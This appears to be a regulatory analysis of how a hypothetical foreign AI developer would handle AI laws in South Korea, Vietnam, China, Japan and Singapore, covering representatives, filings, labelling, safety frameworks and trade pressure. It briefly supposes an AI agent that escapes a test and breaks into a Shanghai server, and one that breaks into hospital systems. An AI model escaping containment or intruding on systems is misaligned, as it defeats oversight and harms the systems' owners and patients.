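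Companies have other reasons to hesitate. A ministry official told Son, a reporter at the Korean news site DigitalToday, that companies worry less about the penalty than about how complying with South Korean law might affect their contracts and their position under international law. People in the industry said the companies already talk to the ministry regularly and saw no urgency. Some may also be waiting for the rules to change. A bill from May would require companies that have a South Korean subsidiary to name it first, and the National Information Society Agency has commissioned a study on the criteria and procedure. However, Anthropic's filing shows that a company can comply with the rule as it stands.

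The ministry's form is also separate from a similar duty under privacy law. The Asia Business Daily reported that in September 2025 the privacy commission found 16 foreign companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, that had subsidiaries in South Korea but had named other bodies as their privacy representatives. An amendment in force since 2 October 2025 required them to name the subsidiary instead. The deadline was 2 April 2026, and OpenAI updated its South Korean privacy policy the day before. So OpenAI met the privacy duty on time but did not meet a very similar AI duty. The obvious difference is that the privacy commission had inspected companies, told them individually to change and set a date.

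Privacy law has also kept a foreign chatbot off the market. In February 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app in South Korea after the commission raised concerns about how it handled personal data. Downloads resumed in late April.

### One model, three products

The invented company's model passes 10^26 FLOP and is among the most advanced, so the company should assume that Article 32 applies, including the duty to report to the minister. It may not know how many reports to write, because the threshold applies to AI systems, not to the models inside them, as the US trade group CCIA pointed out in its 2025 comments on the draft decree. Under that wording, the chatbot and the agent could need separate assessments although they run on the same model. One report with a chapter on each product would be reasonable, but the missing safety notice should specify whether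 that is enough.

If a South Korean business builds a hiring tool on a foreign developer's model through an API, the business must deal with its own customers, run the risk plan and publish its safeguards. The developer only has to make an effort to supply the information the business needs. It could reduce disputes by writing one technical description for all such businesses.

In Vietnam the chatbot is probably medium-risk, so the company would have to prepare a dossier and notify the ministry through the portal before launch, or by 1 March 2027 if the chatbot was already running on 1 March 2026. The chatbot would not need a conformity assessment. The API on its own needs no classification, but a Hanoi start-up that puts its own name on an API-based app is the app's provider and must do the paperwork.

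The agent is the difficult case. Suppose a Vietnamese bank wants it to make high-value transfers without human approval, a use on the high-risk list. If the developer sells the agent for that purpose under its own name, it is the provider of a high-risk system and must have a lawful contact point in Vietnam. If the system also needs outside certification, the developer must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. Tilleke & Gibbins notes that Decree 142 does not clarify how these requirements apply to services from abroad. The developer could avoid the question by requiring human approval of such transfers in its software and its contract. It is unclear who becomes the provider if the bank removes the approval step.

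South Korea requires a representative because of a company's size, while Vietnam requires one because of what a particular system does. A small American maker of surgical robots may therefore need a representative in Hanoi but not in Seoul. The invented company, with its ordinary chatbot, may need one only in Seoul.

### China: file first or stay out

The company would need to complete the same security assessment and filing as domestic developers before opening its chatbot to the Chinese public. The measures also count a company that offers generative AI to the public through an API as a provider. Foreign investors must also follow the foreign investment rules, which restrict ownership of many internet services.

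The leading American developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have not tried to file their chatbots in China and do not offer them on the mainland. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other unsupported places in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are based, from using its services, citing security risks. The filing rules only partly explain why these services are missing, because the developers would probably keep most of them out anyway. Apple, which sells phones in China, chose Alibaba's models for its AI features there, as Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025.

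A foreign company that stays out of China can still face sanctions under its Cybersecurity Law. Article 77 used to cover foreign organisations and individuals whose activities endangered China's critical information infrastructure. Since 1 January 2026 it has covered any of their activities that endanger the country's cybersecurity, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. If the consequences are serious, the public security authorities and other departments may freeze the organisation's assets or impose other sanctions.

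The agent incidents of 2026 show how this could matter. If the invented company's agent escaped a test and broke into a server in Shanghai, Chinese officials could treat that as an activity endangering cybersecurity, even though the company has no Chinese users. The translation in Haynes Boone's *Strictest Amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law In Effect* (2026) doesn't mention intent, so it is unclear whether an accident would count. A freeze would hurt only a company with assets that Chinese authorities can reach, but many American technology companies have suppliers or staff in China.

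A foreign developer's duties come from the CAC's measures and from Article 77. Article 20 places no duties on companies, although Haynes Boone advises that the amendment requires operators, including foreign ones, to control risks throughout AI development.

### Japan and Singapore: little to file

In Japan, a foreign developer should expect government requests like those OpenAI received over Sora and X received over Grok. It needs someone who can answer a ministry quickly in Japanese, although no law requires it to appoint such a person. Foreign developers have mostly cooperated before anyone complained. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all submitted reports in the first round of the Hiroshima AI Process in April 2025, and Anthropic signed a cooperation memorandum with Japan's AI Safety Institute when it opened its Tokyo office that October.

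Singapore's optional testing may add little to the developer's own evaluations of the chatbot. It is more useful for the agent, because a Singapore bank that has to meet the central bank's AI guidelines will probably ask for evidence about how the agent works in the bank's own setting. The developer and the bank could get that evidence by testing the agent together in the assurance sandbox, and the developer could show the method to other banks.

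### One label for several markets

Labelling rules differ in their details, although regulators in every market want people to know when AI made something. The table below includes the European Union because most global developers already have to comply with its AI Act.

| Jurisdiction | Telling people they are using AI | Mark that software can read | Label that people can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
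| South Korea | Required in advance | Allowed for ordinary output, with at least one notice in text or speech | Required for output that could pass for real |
| Vietnam | Required through the product's design | Required on audio, images and video | Required from deployers where content could mislead |
| China | Required in or around the chat | Required in the file's metadata | Required, with a minimum size |
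| Japan | Advised | Advised "as necessary" | Left to the company |
| Singapore | Advised | Encouraged | No general duty |
| European Union | Required since 2 August 2026 | Required, with existing systems given until 2 December 2026 | Required for deepfakes |

Suppose a user asks the chatbot for a realistic picture of a flooded railway station and downloads it. The company adds signed metadata to every picture under C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from, and prints "Made with AI" in a corner.

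In South Korea that is probably enough, even for a downloaded picture, if people can clearly recognise the words. The International Trade Administration advises American companies to write notices in Korean. In Vietnam the metadata should satisfy the provider's duty. A news site that publishes the picture has its own duty to tell readers, which the printed words would help it do. The same file does more than Japan or Singapore asks.

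The file would not comply in China, where the mandatory standard requires lettering at least 54 pixels high on a picture whose shortest side is 1,080 pixels, and metadata in the standard's own fields. A developer could use the Chinese size everywhere, but most users outside China would find it intrusive and some would crop it out. A company that does not serve China has no reason to use that size. It can comply with the rules in the other four states, and most of the European rules, with one system and translated wording.

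Text is harder to label because people copy it without its metadata. Vietnam's marking rule does not cover text. South Korea's general labelling duty does, so the company would rely on a notice in the chat window. China accepts a label in the text or in the interface around it.

Labelling is hardest when the developer provides its model through an API. The developer can put metadata into each picture the model generates, but a customer's software may remove it, and the developer does not control what appears on the customer's screen. CCIA therefore wanted South Korea to place the notice and labelling duties only on the companies that deal with users. Its argument is convincing for visible notices but much weaker for hidden marks, which the developer is best placed to add. One of the bills now before the National Assembly would divide the duties this way.

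CCIA also asked South Korea to accept compliance with equivalent foreign rules. A company that met the European labelling rules, for example, would be treated as meeting the South Korean ones. The ministry might be able to do this for advance notices without amending the decree, because the draft let the minister recognise "other methods". The minister would have to add a language condition, since many South Koreans would not understand an English notice written for European users.

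### Reusing safety work

The invented company's safety framework, which sets out how it tests a model for dangerous abilities and what it does when it finds them, is also fairly reusable across jurisdictions. The company needs one for Europe, where its model is far above the 10^25 threshold. Most large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and New York has begun registering companies before its AI safety law takes effect in 2027, ZDNet Korea reported in November.

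South Korea's Article 32 requires much the same content. CCIA attacked the threshold but conceded that the requirements are "not onerous" and match what the industry already does voluntarily. The company could probably translate its European framework, add a chapter on South Korean users and submit it through its representative. Japan's second Basic Plan calls for the safety institute to evaluate the same kind of model, so the company could offer the institute the same test results.

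The framework is much less useful in Vietnam and China. Vietnam's dossier covers how a particular system is used, which a test of whether the model can help design a pathogen does not measure. However, according to Tilleke & Gibbins, officials accept equivalent international documentation standards, so the company need not write the dossier from scratch. China's security assessment tests whether the model produces content that the authorities prohibit. A developer would have to write new test questions and probably train a separate version of the model, which would answer political questions badly for users elsewhere.

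A foreign developer needs one process for reporting incidents, with separate forms for each country. If its AI agent broke into hospital systems in Seoul and Hanoi and the developer noticed at once, South Korea's draft safety notice would require a first report within 24 hours, and Vietnam's deadline for urgent incidents would be 72 hours. If patients' data in Singapore also leaked, the developer would have to notify the data protection commission there within three calendar days of concluding that the breach was serious enough to report. The developer can build its process around the shortest deadline, but it has to decide separately for each country whether the incident must be reported.

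### Work on common standards

Governments have done part of the alignment, mostly by publishing comparisons between voluntary texts. Singapore's IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mapped AI Verify onto NIST's AI risk management framework in 2023, and Japan's safety institute did the same for the Japanese business guidelines in 2024. A company that has documented its work under the American framework can look up which Singaporean or Japanese recommendations it has already followed. IMDA has also mapped AI Verify onto ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. Outside bodies can certify companies against this standard, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate is good evidence of orderly management in any of the five states, but it does not replace a filing in China or a notification in Vietnam.

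South Korea, Japan and Singapore, but not China or Vietnam, also belong to an international network of AI safety institutes that has run joint tests of models and agents. Joint tests could eventually spare a developer from repeating the same evaluation in those three countries, but none of them has promised to accept another's results.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which includes Singapore and Vietnam, published a voluntary guide on AI governance and ethics in 2024. In August 2026 Vietnam's deputy prime minister, Lê Tiến Châu, called for common principles based on the guide. He was speaking about AI in law-making and law enforcement (Viet Nam News, *Deputy PM calls on ASEAN to develop AI use principles*, 2026), so the proposal would not help a chatbot company. Because Vietnam's law is binding and Singapore's frameworks are voluntary, ASEAN could at most align the vocabulary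 and the technical documents.

European rules may do more to align the five states than any Asian body. Choi Kyoung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, said South Korea may look to the EU's specific criteria when it revises its provisions on deepfakes and high-impact AI (이 and 남 2026, *EU AI법 집행 본격화*). But Europe is now behind on high-risk uses, having postponed its duties for stand-alone systems in fields such as hiring and credit to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into products to 2 August 2028. A developer that hoped to reuse its European compliance documents for hiring software in South Korea may have to write the South Korean ones first.

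### American pressure on South Korean rules

South Korea's AI rules have become part of a wider trade dispute with the United States. In October 2025 CCIA listed the draft enforcement decree among measures that it believes unduly target and discriminate against American companies. In its comments on the draft, CCIA argued that a training computation threshold of 10^26 would mostly catch American developers and leave out South Korean and Chinese competitors, possibly in breach of South Korea's trade agreements with the United States and the World Trade Organization. It cited DeepSeek-V3, which was highly capable but was trained with far less computation.

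The threshold mainly affects American companies, because few others can afford such training runs. But it applies equally to a South Korean developer that reaches 10^26, and it requires work that American developers say they do anyway. CCIA's point about efficiency is stronger, because it would hold even if every developer were South Korean.

ITIF, a Washington think tank, wanted South Korea's National Assembly to drop the revenue and user tests that decide which foreign developers need a local representative, and to require one only for high-impact systems. That would treat a small foreign company with a dangerous product more consistently than the current rule does. It would also exempt most frontier developers, even though the representative's first listed task is to submit those developers' safety results.

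The US government has applied pressure more broadly. On 31 March 2026 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) published its annual report on trade barriers. The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* reports that the part on South Korea grew to ten pages. A new section covers the purchase of AI infrastructure, where USTR sees discrimination against American suppliers. In April USTR's head, Jamieson Greer, told a House hearing that foreign digital rules were an area of focus (Financial News, 2026). In July South Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, went to Washington and assured Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud division and others that the country's digital laws do not single out any nation or company (*美 301조 후속조치 앞두고 (박, 2026)*). A month later Senator Bernie Moreno urged Greer to act against what the senator called the aggressive targeting of American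 companies.

The AI Basic Act has become less prominent in these complaints. In November 2025 the two governments agreed that South Korea's digital laws would not discriminate against American companies. On the first anniversary, CCIA (2026) named the remaining problems as access to public cloud contracts, competition enforcement, network usage fees and several draft bills, especially one on online platforms, but did not mention the AI law. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity* that USTR based the tariffs of up to 15 per cent it proposed that month on a claim about excess manufacturing capacity.

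It is hard to tell how much trade pressure changed the AI rules. The ministry softened them during the same months, but South Korean companies had asked for much of the same relief, and the ministry wanted light rules from the start. Trade pressure may matter more from now on. The ministry plans to fine foreign companies for the first time in 2027. It would have to do so while its government is negotiating over tariffs, and most of the large developers it could fine would be American.

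### Who pays for unsettled rules

The case that unsettled rules give companies room to shape them is fairly strong for large developers. CCIA's 2025 comments show what the industry asked for and what it received:

| Request to the ministry | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Suspend enforcement for six months, preferably a year | At least a year |
| Move the three conditions for large models from the guidelines into the decree | The signed decree contains them |
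| Judge models by capability instead of computation | The threshold remains |
| Exclude fine-tuned versions of large models | The July 2026 draft notice still covers some |
| Stop requiring companies to publish their safeguards | The duty remains, except for trade secrets |

CCIA was one of many groups that commented, so the first two can't be credited to it alone. Companies with a local presence also have access that written comments don't provide. The South Korean ministry discusses the Act with foreign developers in a separate consultative body. OpenAI has had a memorandum of understanding with the ministry since October 2025, and Anthropic opened a Seoul office in June 2026 with plans for its own policy staff. Amazon's cloud division has called South Korea's first year, with its emphasis on guidance over punishment, a reference case for other countries (*AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"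 (심, 2026)*). Its view isn't neutral, because it is a supplier that benefits from light enforcement.

A small entrant, such as a ten-person American start-up that sells an image app built on the invented company's API, has none of this. It is below every South Korean threshold for a representative, so it doesn't have to appoint one. But it must still notify users, work out whether its labels are adequate, prepare a Vietnamese dossier, and pay a lawyer in each country to advise on what the guidelines leave open. These costs are nearly as high for a small company as for a large one. The large developer can also send a lawyer to the hearing when South Korea revises its labelling rules, whereas the start-up may learn of the change from a customer.

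The start-up could also reduce its own work by reusing the larger company's. If the API returned pictures with metadata that met the rules in South Korea, Vietnam and Europe, and came with a description the start-up could use in its dossiers, most of the remaining work would be translation. The large developer has a commercial reason to provide this, because customers prefer an API that they can lawfully build on. Officials could make it more likely by settling which marks they accept, since at present the developer would have to guess, and a wrong guess would affect every company that relies on the API.
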